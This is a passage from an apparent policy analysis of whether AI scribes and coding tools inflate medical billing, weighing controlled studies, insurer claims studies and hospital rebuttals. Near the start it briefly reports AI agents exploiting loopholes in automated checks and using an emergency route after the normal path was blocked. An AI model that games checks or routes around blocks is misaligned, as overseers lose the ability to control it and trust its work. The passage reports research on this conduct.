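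A field experiment in China suggests that such a slant in AI advice can affect care even when a doctor makes the decisions. The experiment, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 10,000 visits to a public hospital and offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned about medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Among patients offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87 percent, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent. Only 17 percent of them used the chatbot, so the effect on users was presumably much larger. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

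The advice reached those doctors through their patients, while a scribe's draft goes straight to the doctor who signs it. That could make the draft more influential, but doctors might also be more skeptical of software than of a patient in the room.

Compliance filters are harder to judge because no experiment tested one on a billing tool. Li and colleagues built loopholes into some of their automated checks, such as one that confirmed a safety log existed without verifying its contents, and agents exploited loopholes like this. A billing filter that only looks for certain words in the note has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues examined a sample of 178 violations committed under pressure. The most common route, used in 52 cases, was an emergency option that the agent turned to after the normal path was blocked. A filter would be safer if it sent rejected codes to a human coder instead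 of letting the tool reword the note and try again.

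## Do clinicians bill more after they start using an AI scribe?

Billing tends to rise after clinicians get an AI scribe. Estimates of the extra revenue range from $167 to about $1,000 a month per clinician, and some of that revenue comes from seeing more patients. The estimates differ partly because many studies did not compare clinicians who used a scribe with clinicians who didn't use one.

### What happened at UCSF

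Holmgren and colleagues studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at UCSF Health, the University of California's health system in San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF began offering its physicians an AI scribe in August 2023 and widened the offer in March 2024. Of the physicians studied, 698 adopted a scribe and 867 did not. UCSF did not require adopters to see more patients.

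The study used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in billing among physicians without a scribe from the change among adopters over the same weeks. For example, if adopters went from 31 to 34 RVUs a week while the others went from 30 to 31, the estimated effect would be 2, because 1 of the adopters' 3 extra RVUs would probably have come anyway. Comparing each physician with their own past also removes lasting differences between physicians, such as a habit of working longer hours. Holmgren and colleagues also adjusted for visit length, the patient's other illnesses, the insurer and several other factors.

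The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the scribe. Their trends were similar before adoption, which supports that assumption. But physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and the method can't separate the scribe's effect from the effect of other changes a physician made in the same month, such as adding a clinic session.

After adopting an AI scribe, physicians billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week than expected from the comparison group's trend. They also had 0.80 more visits a week. The share of claims that insurers denied did not change.

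The yearly revenue figure of $3,044 is based on 1.81 extra RVUs a week for 52 weeks, or about 94 RVUs, at roughly $32.34 each under Medicare's 2025 fee schedule. A physician who works 46 weeks would bring in about an extra $2,700.

Extra visits seem to account for a little under half of this increase in RVUs. UCSF's summary reports increases of 5.8 percent in RVUs and 2.8 percent in visits, which imply a starting point of about 31 RVUs and 29 visits a week, or 1.09 RVUs per visit. At that rate, 0.80 extra visits a week would bring in 0.87 RVUs. The rest of the increase, worth about $1,600 a year, would come from billing more per visit.

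The split between extra visits and more RVUs per visit is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week, so they could account for anywhere from 3 to 94 percent of the added RVUs. The interval for the increase in RVUs per visit is narrower, 0.02 to 0.07, so extra visits probably don't explain the whole gain. But more RVUs per visit can mean either a higher visit level or an additional service, such as a minor procedure. Holmgren has said it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from more services and how much from changes in coding.

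### Larger controlled studies

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of design to study 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems. The two studies overlap because 552 of the 1,809 adopters came from UCSF. Adopters had 0.49 more visits a week, and their estimated revenue from office visits rose by $167 a month (interval $87 to $248).

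Extra visits alone could account for that revenue. An additional 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, so the gain comes to roughly $79 per extra visit. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) applied Medicare prices to visits at McLeod Health, a hospital system in the Carolinas, and valued an extra visit by a returning patient at about $118. The five-system result therefore gives no clear sign of clinicians billing higher codes, although the interval is wide enough to allow a modest rise.

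In the same study, average weekly visits fell less for adopters, from 28.2 to 26.8, than for the other clinicians, from 26.3 to 24.5. A before-and-after comparison of adopters alone would have been misleading, because it would have looked as if scribes reduced the number of patients seen.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, found a much larger effect. They studied a large academic network that gave its physicians access to Abridge at different times, and compared those who had access with those still waiting. Physicians did not know exactly when they would get access, so they were less likely to have timed other changes to match. Access raised monthly work RVUs by about 20 percent. Physicians with access had five or six more visits a month and about three more visits at level 4 or 5, the two highest levels.

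Three high-level visits out of five or six extra ones is not an unusual share, though Aslim and colleagues describe this as a shift toward more complex patients. At McLeod, 68 percent of returning patients' visits were already at level 4 or 5 before physicians started using the scribe. The extra visits explain the 20 percent rise only if physicians started with few visits. Five or six more a month is an increase of about 20 percent for a physician with 28 visits a month, but under 5 percent for one with 28 a week. In the second case, most of the gain would have to come from more RVUs per visit.

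If a fuller note moves the same visit from level 3 to level 4, coding intensity has risen, even if level 4 is correct. The paper's introduction is therefore wrong to rule out higher coding intensity on the grounds that the scribe records each visit more completely, so the codes reflect care that physicians really gave.

A smaller study suggests that the effect may take time to appear. Financial productivity in one system's academic primary care clinics was 1.5 percent higher at day 10, which was not statistically significant, and 12.1 percent higher at day 50 (I.M. Matters, 2025). The researchers warned of selection bias.

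### Six health systems, before and after

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the data company Trilliant Health, covers six health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. Trilliant used insurance claims to calculate the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 in 2018 and 2024.

| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Returning patients, 2018 | Returning patients, 2024 |
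|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

These are large shifts, but the study compared the six systems only with their own past. Most of the period also came before scribes were common, since adoption sped up only in the last two years or so, according to Trilliant. High-level visits could have become more common even without scribes, because the current rules for visit levels, which took effect in 2021, put less weight on the patient's history and the physical exam than the old ones did.

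Billing at higher levels was also rising nationwide, according to Trilliant's earlier research. In physician offices, the share of visits billed at level 4 for returning patients rose from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023, a gain of 6.5 percentage points in five years. The six systems gained 7 to 12 points in six years for levels 4 and 5 together, so much of their increase might have happened without AI scribes.

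High-level visits by returning patients also became more common in every group of diagnoses between 2021 and 2024. The increase ranged from 2 points for ear diseases to 16 points for a category that includes check-ups. The rules didn't change in those years, but clinicians may have needed time to get used to them.

Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would require some kind of conspiracy across unrelated health systems. But systems that face the same prices and buy similar software can all move toward higher codes without coordinating. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, acknowledged in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that there is no hard evidence on whether the higher codes are more accurate or overstated. Oakes also said that the company's main customers are generally hospitals and health systems.

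Oakes mentioned that the six systems did not all adopt scribes at the same time, which would allow a better test. If the use of high-level codes jumped at each system soon after it adopted scribes, but not at similar systems without them, scribes would be a much more likely cause.

### Where the $1,004 figure comes from

The most quoted estimate, from a single multihospital system, is that better documentation and coding brought in an average of $1,004 more per provider per month. It appears in *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which cites KLAS's *Suki ROI Validations 2026*, a set of case studies of three customers of the AI scribe vendor Suki. Suki asked KLAS to include improved visit coding among the outcomes.

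The system is McLeod Health, where KLAS measured 32 users before and after they got the scribe. The other two customers gained less from coding, with $862 a month at FMOL Health (91 users) and $178 at Rush University System for Health (186 users). The average across all three, weighted by number of users, is about $465 a month.

Frost, McLeod's own paper on the same rollout, attributes $379 a month to higher codes, compared with $1,004 in the KLAS report. Both give the same total of $2,629 for higher codes and extra visits together. KLAS included new patients, while Frost looked only at returning patients of 23 clinicians, which may explain part of the gap. For returning patients, KLAS reports a 5.0 percent increase in level 5 visits, the most expensive kind, whereas Frost found a slight decrease.

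Even the $379 is uncertain. The rise in the share of level 4 visits, from 60.9 to 64.7 percent, was borderline statistically significant, and Frost had no control group to rule out seasonal changes. McLeod did no special audit of the codes during the pilot. After submitting the paper, Frost was invited to join the vendor's advisory board.

Other sources have repeated the larger number without most of this context. A webinar notice, Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *From Anecdote to Evidence* (2026), presents $1,004 as the average gain in a study of all three systems. In October, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) still reported the figure as a finding from the Peterson institute. Axios was more careful, reporting gains of "as much as $1,000".

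The institute also relied on what workshop participants said. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers agreed in private that scribes were "one hundred percent" raising coding intensity. Their agreement is notable because insurers and providers have opposing financial interests, but it does not show how large the effect is. The institute says that claims data do not yet show the full impact.

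### Diagnoses and randomized trials

Medicare Advantage pays for diagnoses, so visit levels are not a complete measure of billing. Dai and colleagues cite a 14 percent increase at Riverside Health in the number of diagnoses per visit that count toward risk adjustment. They also cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

Riverside's medical information chief told Healthcare Brew that scribes had not led to more visits. If that and the reported 11 percent rise in work RVUs are both right, the rise came from billing more per visit. But the RVU and diagnosis figures come from a page on Abridge's website.

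Randomized trials would avoid self-selection, but none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported visit levels or RVUs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to usual care. HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* (2025) lists the trial's outcomes as time spent on notes and survey scores.

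In one randomized trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, billing diagnosis codes became more accurate with AI-generated notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but chance decides who gets it first. The result is evidence against the idea that scribes simply pad the record. It does not show what happened to payments, because more accurate codes can lead to higher or lower payments than the ones they replace.

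### Shorter notes in the emergency department

In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) found that a scribe used at Stanford shortened notes, a counterexample to the idea that scribes raise billing by making notes longer. They examined 10,344 emergency visits, 18 percent of them with a scribe. Notes were typically nearly 9,000 characters long, and those written with the scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for age, urgency, number of diagnoses and other factors.

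Physicians chose at each visit whether to use the scribe, and they used it more often for younger and less urgent patients. The adjustment may not have fully accounted for that difference. The result can also be the opposite in other settings. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a study in which scribe notes were longer.

Preiksaitis and colleagues did not measure billing. Note length is a poor indicator of billing because a note can get shorter overall and still gain the one line that supports a higher visit level.

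### Why the estimates differ so much

| Setting | Design | Change in billing per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Five academic systems | Controlled, mostly volunteers | $167 a month, including extra visits |
| UCSF | Controlled, volunteers | $254 a month (5.8% more RVUs), including extra visits |
| Academic network with Abridge | Controlled, staggered access | About 20% more work RVUs, including extra visits |
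| Academic primary care | Observational, one system | 1.5% more at day 10, 12.1% more at day 50 |
| Riverside Health | Reported by the health system | 11% more work RVUs |
| McLeod Health, 23 clinicians | Before and after | $379 a month from codes alone |
| Three Suki customers | Before and after | $178, $862 and $1,004 a month from codes alone |
| Six health systems, 2018–2024 | Before and after | 7–12 points more high-level visits for returning patients, 14–20 for new ones |

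The results differ partly because the studies included different clinicians. UCSF counted every visit after a physician got access, including visits where the scribe was off. McLeod and FMOL included only clinicians who used Suki regularly, and McLeod limited its pilot to the 30 percent of physicians who were already most efficient at documentation. In the five-system study, clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits gained about twice as many extra visits as adopters overall.

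Voluntary adoption may also inflate the estimates. Pearlman (2025) notes that early adopters tend to differ from other clinicians and that most scribe studies have no control group. A physician who wants a busier practice has more reason to try a scribe and may also watch billing more closely. But self-selection can't explain all of the increase, because one of the largest effects came from the Abridge rollout, where physicians did not choose when they got access.

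Billing may also have had less room to rise at Rush. Rush had previously used a scribe product with human support, so its notes may already have been fairly complete. That could help explain why Rush gained only $178 from the same software that brought McLeod $1,004 by KLAS's count.

Scribes that also suggest billing codes might raise billing more, but no study has compared the same scribe with that feature on and off. At least one buyer valued that feature. McLeod chose Suki for its wider range of features, including billing and coding assistance, even though evaluators who didn't know which vendor had written which notes preferred another company's.

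The controlled studies make it likely that clinicians bill more once they have a scribe. An increase of a few percent is better supported than the $1,004 figure, but larger effects are possible, since the Abridge rollout found a 20 percent increase. The evidence for higher billing per visit is weaker because it comes mainly from UCSF, where volunteers at one institution billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit, a rise of 3 or 4 percent.

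### What unchanged denials can't show

UCSF takes the steady denial rate as a sign that the AI-generated notes met payers' standards. Those standards are a much weaker test than accuracy, because insurers seldom read the note, and when they do, they read the one the scribe drafted. Some insurers also pay for a lower-level visit when they doubt a high-level one, which may not show up as a denial.

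A real change in denials could also be too small to notice. Suppose a scribe causes 5 visits in 100 to be billed one level higher. If insurers deny 20 percent of those five claims and 10 percent of the others, the overall denial rate rises only from 10 to 10.5 percent. If insurers deny the five no more often than the others, the rate stays at 10 percent even when all five codes are wrong.

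## When hospitals code more illness, are their patients sicker?

Hospital claims can be checked for treatment mismatch, unlike most office-visit claims, because some treatments, such as blood transfusions, appear on the claim under their own codes. In two studies published in 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association found such mismatches among privately insured patients and attributed part of them to AI coding tools. There is fairly good evidence that some hospitals overcoded one diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

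### What the insurers found in March

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined hospital claims from April 2022 through March 2025 for Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data company. They included only DRGs with more than one severity tier, and called a stay complex if its claim had a CC or an MCC. They compared the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew fastest with all the others.

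In maternity care, they looked at acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. It counts as a CC, so coding it can move a delivery into a higher-paying tier. They compared hospitals where the share of deliveries with this code grew by more than 30 percent with hospitals where it grew less or fell.

| Share of stays | Second quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2025 |
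|---|---|---|
| Complex, fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Coded anemia, fast-growth maternity hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-growth maternity hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Coded anemia, other maternity hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other maternity hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The complex share rose by 13 percentage points at the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest and by 4.2 points at the others. This comparison starts in spring and ends in winter, when the share tends to be higher. At the other hospitals, it fell by about 1.5 points after each of the two winters in the middle of the period. Comparing the first quarters of 2023 and 2025 avoids this seasonal difference and gives gains of 9.5 and 2.0 points. The season therefore explains a good part of the rise at the other hospitals but little of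 the gap between the two groups.

To put a price on the change, Wennberg and colleagues compared actual spending with what the insurers would have spent if the complex share had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. For a single type of stay, the calculation comes to

extra spending = number of stays × rise in complex share × price difference between tiers

If a complex stay costs $8,000 more than a simple one and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50 to 54 percent, the extra spending is 1,000 × 0.04 × $8,000, or $320,000, whether or not the 40 additional complex patients were really sicker. Using this method, the study attributes to coding about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024, or about 1.8 percentage points. This is better read as an upper limit for inflated coding, because it includes any real increase in illness.

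The anemia code alone added an estimated $22 million. The study gives this total for the whole period, but a companion web page, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives it for one year.

### Anemia without transfusions

The transfusion rate at the fast-growth maternity hospitals rose by half, from a very low 8 per 1,000 deliveries to 12, although Wennberg and colleagues describe it as flat. Over the same period, diagnoses rose from 40 to 123 per 1,000. It is unclear how many of those 83 extra diagnoses the 4 extra transfusions per 1,000 can justify.

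Using the other maternity hospitals as a rough yardstick, we can estimate how much of the increase was excess. They recorded 7.2 anemia diagnoses per transfusion in 2022 and 7.5 in 2025. At those ratios, the fast-growth hospitals would have recorded about 57 diagnoses per 1,000 deliveries in 2022 and 89 in 2025. They seem to have undercoded anemia by about 17 diagnoses per 1,000 deliveries in 2022 and overcoded it by about 34 in 2025. By this estimate, of the 83 extra diagnoses per 1,000 deliveries, 17 made up for earlier undercoding, 32 matched the rise in transfusions, and 34 were excess.

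These numbers are very approximate. Rounding in the published rates alone could put the excess anywhere from 25 to 41, and the calculation assumes that the other hospitals code anemia correctly. Hospitals that started out recording too little anemia had real cases to find, so catching up can explain part of their increase, but it can't easily explain why their rates rose so far above those of other hospitals.

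The strongest evidence comes from patients' charts. At one hospital system, which was among the largest national outliers, the share of maternity admissions with the anemia code rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent between 2022 and 2024. A Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer audited maternity cases there with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria.

If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 47 of the 235 patients coded per 1,000 admissions had the condition by the insurer's criteria, and at least 188 did not. The system had coded only 29 per 1,000 in 2022. Even if all 29 were correct, it could have found up to 18 more real cases per 1,000 while adding ten times as many unsupported ones. A hospital can correct undercoding and upcode at the same time, using the same code.

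This is clinical validation, which is much more direct evidence about accuracy than transfusion counts are. But the study doesn't report how many charts the insurer read, how it picked them or which criteria it used, and an insurer that wants its money back has a reason to choose strict criteria. An auditor would also expect to find the most errors at an extreme outlier, so the 20 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

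### The September follow-up

The association's second study extended the data through 2025. More severe coding added $942 million to the costs of Blue Cross Blue Shield companies over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, according to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of the increase.

Among patients who had major bowel surgery, coded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55 percent between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and coded acidosis (too much acid in the body) rose by 33 percent. The association said that treatment did not increase to match. For instance, more patients had a diagnosis of anemia, but the number of transfusions did not rise.

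Percentages like these are hard to judge without the starting rates. A 55 percent rise could be from 2 patients in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to 31. Transfusions also don't show whether a patient's bowel was blocked. A reviewer would need the scan or the surgeon's report to tell.

The association's argument about single laboratory values fits acidosis fairly well, because a blood test can suggest the condition. A partial blockage normally shows up on a scan or during an examination, yet it rose faster, which isn't what we would expect from that argument. AI software can also read scan reports, so the tools could still have contributed to the rise.

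### Was it AI?

Neither study compares hospitals that used AI coding tools with hospitals that didn't. The March study lists announcements by vendors and their customers. In one, Ambience reports a 4 percent increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health. In another, the software company SmarterDx reports $11.3 million a year in new revenue at McLaren Health Care. The study doesn't report whether any of the hospitals named were in the fastest-growing tenth.

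The companion page adds that the association often saw sharp rises in complex coding at hospitals that had publicly disclosed their use of AI. At one of them, the complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after the hospital announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the same state. That is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only one hospital, and the page doesn't explain why the association chose that one. The association then searched nationwide for hospitals with similar patterns. This search can't show that AI caused the patterns, because it used the patterns to decide which hospitals looked like AI users.

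The timing also fits AI adoption less closely than the study suggests. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before much AI adoption, but the complex share in the fastest-growing tenth had already risen from 46.8 to 51.4 percent by the second quarter of 2023, about a third of the total increase. Either something other than AI was raising the share, or AI was already raising it during the baseline period. The companion page gives some support for the second explanation, citing a 2023 survey in which 46 percent of hospitals and health systems used AI in billing, coding or claims.

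AI use alone wasn't enough to produce the largest increases. In a 2024 federal survey that Wennberg and colleagues cite, nearly a third of US hospitals used generative AI. The study classes a tenth of its hospitals as fast-growing. If the survey's share holds for the study's hospitals, about 70 percent of those using AI were outside the fast-growing group, even if every hospital in that group used it. Many of the users outside the group may have used AI for something other than coding. The effect may also depend on the product or on how a hospital sets it up.

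Because the study also picked hospitals by how much their complex share grew, some will have landed in the top tenth by luck. It included hospitals with as few as 500 admissions in three years, or about 42 a quarter. In a hospital that small, chance alone typically moves the complex share by about 8 points in any one quarter. The study doesn't report how the share changed in the slowest-growing tenth. If it fell by nearly as much as the fastest group's rose, chance would explain most of both changes. However, large hospitals have most of the patients, and the fastest group's share rose in ten of the eleven quarters after the first, which is steadier than chance alone would usually produce.

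The association's staff are more careful in interviews than in headlines. Bot Mutiny reports that Luke Chalker, the association's senior vice president for data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools are "playing a role". The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A reasonable reading is that a minority of hospitals changed how they code, that some of those coded well beyond what the charts support, and that AI is a plausible cause in some of them.

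The data belong to the insurers, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the work. Still, the association's Razia Hashmi asked a fair question when the second study came out: why would one of two similar hospitals with similar patients diverge (quoted in Muoio)? If the patients really are similar, sicker patients are a poor explanation, but better documentation at one hospital might be the reason.

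### Is a missing transfusion a sign of a false diagnosis?

Hospitals' defenders have a strong objection to the anemia example, which is that a patient who needs no transfusion can still be anemic. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), which represents finance staff in health care, points out in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases of anemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation.

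The coding rules support this. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, by the documentation specialist Cheryl Ericson, explains that a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if the condition required clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. Ericson adds that the first treatment for heavy bleeding after birth is fluids and drugs that make the uterus contract, not a transfusion. Greater awareness may also have contributed, because hospital accreditors introduced safety measures on maternal bleeding after reports that it was becoming more common.

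But Ericson also says that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries" on this diagnosis and that some hospitals may report it too often. Ericson would not ask a doctor to consider it when the only evidence was routine care, such as the daily blood count that many patients get anyway. AI software that responds to any low value in a blood count would prompt doctors in those cases too, unless it is set to require more evidence.

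The lack of transfusions can't prove that a particular diagnosis is false, but it is better evidence about the group. The other maternity hospitals gave about one transfusion for every seven patients coded with anemia. If the fast-growth hospitals had been treating more women with anemia of the usual severity, their 83 additional diagnoses would have come with about 12 more transfusions, not 4. The additional patients were therefore either less ill than the usual anemia patient or not anemic at all.

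The extra payment is hard to justify whether the added diagnosis is false or real but mild. Medicare's physician panel originally classed a condition as a CC if it would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75 percent of patients, according to Ericson. The higher price is meant to cover that extra care. A mild case that needs only a second blood test may meet the rules for reporting a diagnosis, yet cost the hospital far less than the difference in payment between tiers. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the newly captured diagnoses are legitimate but that some "clinically just don't really matter". Stricter auditors would reject the false diagnoses, but they would have to accept the mild ones unless the rules or the price changed.

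### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) gives several reasons, some stronger than others, why coding intensity could rise without upcoding.

Older and sicker patients may well explain part of the long national trend. But both insurer studies cover people with private insurance, most of whom are under 65, and aging is an especially weak explanation for changes in how hospitals code childbirth. A sicker population also can't readily explain why coded anemia tripled at some maternity hospitals in under three years and hardly changed at others.

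The fact sheet's main number is a 5 percent rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. This index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, which depends on the codes the hospital assigns. If a hospital has 100 pneumonia patients, all coded with a CC, and recodes ten of them with an MCC, its case-mix index for pneumonia rises by 6 percent, though the patients are the same. A rise in the index therefore doesn't show whether the codes or the patients changed. Longer stays would be better evidence of sicker patients, because changing a code doesn't lengthen a stay. The fact sheet mentions longer stays but gives no figures for them.

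The association's best point is that simpler care is moving out of hospitals. If a hospital has 100 patients, 50 of them complex, and starts treating ten of the simple ones without admitting them, the complex share of its admitted patients rises from 50 to 56 percent with no change in coding. At the ordinary hospitals in the March study, moving about 16 percent of simple stays elsewhere would explain the entire 4.2-point rise. At the fastest-growing tenth, 41 percent would have to have moved in under three years, which is much harder to believe. The anemia figures also need another explanation, because hospitals still admit women to give birth.

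The fact sheet cites new coding guidelines, with revised rules for visit levels and changes to the diagnosis codes. Visit levels don't affect DRGs, but new diagnosis codes could. Those codes apply to every hospital at the same time, so they would explain a general rise better than a gap between hospitals.

Hospitals may be coding more illness because AI tools catch conditions that doctors treated but didn't write down. Sacarny's study of heart failure coding showed that hospitals can leave a lot of legitimate revenue uncollected for years, and the fast-growth maternity hospitals appear to have undercoded anemia in 2022. This explanation is plausible for the average hospital, but it doesn't explain the coding at the audited system unless the insurer's criteria were badly wrong.

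The fact sheet states that hospitals maintain "robust auditing and coding compliance programs" and that people still validate the codes. The results of these checks would be good evidence if hospitals published them. For example, a hospital could answer the insurers by showing that its auditors found 95 percent of its new anemia codes met clinical criteria.

The association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy for describing their own members as sicker when it raises their payments. Earlier sections describe plenty of evidence that Medicare Advantage plans code heavily. That evidence is a good reason to distrust insurers' motives, but it doesn't show that hospitals' codes are accurate.

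Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher who studies AI scribes, told a conference in March that the truth about rising codes is "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and higher spending for the same care, according to HFMA. She is likely right, though the mix may vary a lot between hospitals.

### How to tell correction from inflation

Five kinds of evidence would help, and none is enough alone.

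A better treatment test would check for everything doctors do about a condition, which for anemia means iron, repeat blood counts and follow-up appointments as well as transfusions. Insurance claims don't show all of these reliably, but hospital records should. The hospitals' explanation would be much more plausible if iron treatment had tripled along with the diagnosis. If nothing doctors did had changed, the codes would be either false or irrelevant to care.

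Outcomes can show whether patients as a whole got sicker. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a coded complication and stay four days on average, while the other 900 stay two. The hospital then gives the code to 80 more of these patients, who also stay two days. The average stay for coded patients falls from 4 days to 3.1, so the hospital seems to have got better at treating the complication. But the average for all 1,000 patients is still 2.2 days, which suggests that only the coding changed. Added coding can also make a hospital's death rate look better when regulators or patients adjust it for severity.

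This test can't separate mild illness from false diagnoses, because both lower the average. Someone has to read the charts to tell them apart. A fair clinical validation would include patients with and without the code, since a review of coded patients alone can find upcoding but would miss undercoding. Suppose reviewers check the charts of 200 women with the anemia code and 200 with low blood counts but no code. If 20 of the coded women don't meet the criteria and 60 of the uncoded women do, the hospital's bigger problem is undercoding. The reviewers shouldn't know whether a chart dates from before or after the hospital got its AI tool.

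Claims also don't show how many codes a tool removes. A hospital that adds 500 diagnoses and deletes 400 unsupported ones submits the same total as one that adds 100 and deletes none, but the first has corrected far more of its records. The tool's logs could show the difference. The vendor case studies that Wennberg and colleagues list measure success by revenue or higher coding complexity, neither of which would show it.

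Researchers need to know when each hospital switched the tool on to find out whether it caused the change, and that date may be months after a press release. A chain of 20 hospitals could use the stepped-wedge design of the UW Health scribe trial, for example by starting the tool at two hospitals a month in random order. This would test whether the tool led hospitals to code more illness but not whether the codes were wrong, so the most informative study would also include chart reviews. Hospital chains and vendors already have the necessary data, and a chain about to install a tool could run this study at modest cost.

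### What extra codes mean for patients

A diagnosis on a bill can also end up in the patient's medical record. Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which sells AI software for health care administration, told CNBC that this is a reason to be wary of fully autonomous coding, and that "we're in danger of trusting it too much". A future doctor who reads that a woman had a serious hemorrhage might order tests she doesn't need or plan her next delivery differently. These harms are plausible, but neither insurer study measured how often they occur.

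Missed diagnoses can hurt patients too. Untreated anemia after childbirth can cause weakness, dizziness and shortness of breath. If an AI tool flags a low blood count that a doctor overlooked, and the doctor then prescribes iron, the patient is better off and the higher bill may be fair. But if the tool runs after she has gone home, it can raise the bill and will help her only if somebody calls her back.

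How much more a patient pays depends on their insurance. If a code adds $2,000 to the price of a stay, a patient who owes 20 percent pays $400 more, while one who pays a fixed charge per stay, or has already reached the yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs, pays nothing extra. Everyone in the plan shares the rest through premiums. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* makes the same point about premiums and out-of-pocket costs, though an insurer has its own reasons to blame hospitals for a premium increase.

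So far, the amounts per person are small. Blue Cross Blue Shield companies cover over 100 million people, so $942 million over two years comes to about $5 per member per year. If the study covered only the 62 million members in the March analysis, the amount would be about $8. Even these figures assume that all of the additional coding was unwarranted.

The consulting firm PwC predicts that employers' medical costs will rise by 9 percent in 2027, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). PwC names AI-enabled documentation as one of the largest drivers and attributes its financial effect more to coded severity, the mix of cases and the amount paid per claim than to people using more care. But Fortune (2026) notes that labor and supplies still account for more of the increase than AI does.

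## What happens when insurers use AI to cut the same bills?

An insurer collects premiums, or a monthly sum per member in Medicare Advantage, and keeps more of that money when it pays for less care. Its financial measure is the spending it avoids, which is a proxy for care that patients didn't need. An AI tool can raise that measure by refusing to cover either useless procedures or useful ones, and the savings look the same in the accounts.

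The earlier model of unsupported coding also applies to insurers' denials. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal 12 percent of denied requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment) and win 82 percent of those appeals, according to PHTI. The insurer therefore has to reverse about 10 percent of its denials, so denying a $1,000 service saves it about $900 on average, before administrative costs. An insurer that considered only money would have little reason to avoid wrong denials unless they drew far more appeals than correct ones.

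### nH Predict and PxDx

Reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have become more common, especially in Medicare Advantage, and have led to class actions and congressional investigations, according to *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026). The two best-known cases involve UnitedHealth and Cigna.

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after a hospital stay. Patients and their families sued in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the model to decide on rehabilitation care while knowing that it had a 90 percent error rate, as Common Dreams summarizes the complaint. But the complaint bases that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and it also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of members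 appeal. If both numbers are right, about two of every 1,000 denials were appealed and nearly all of those were reversed, which leaves 998 that no appeal tested.

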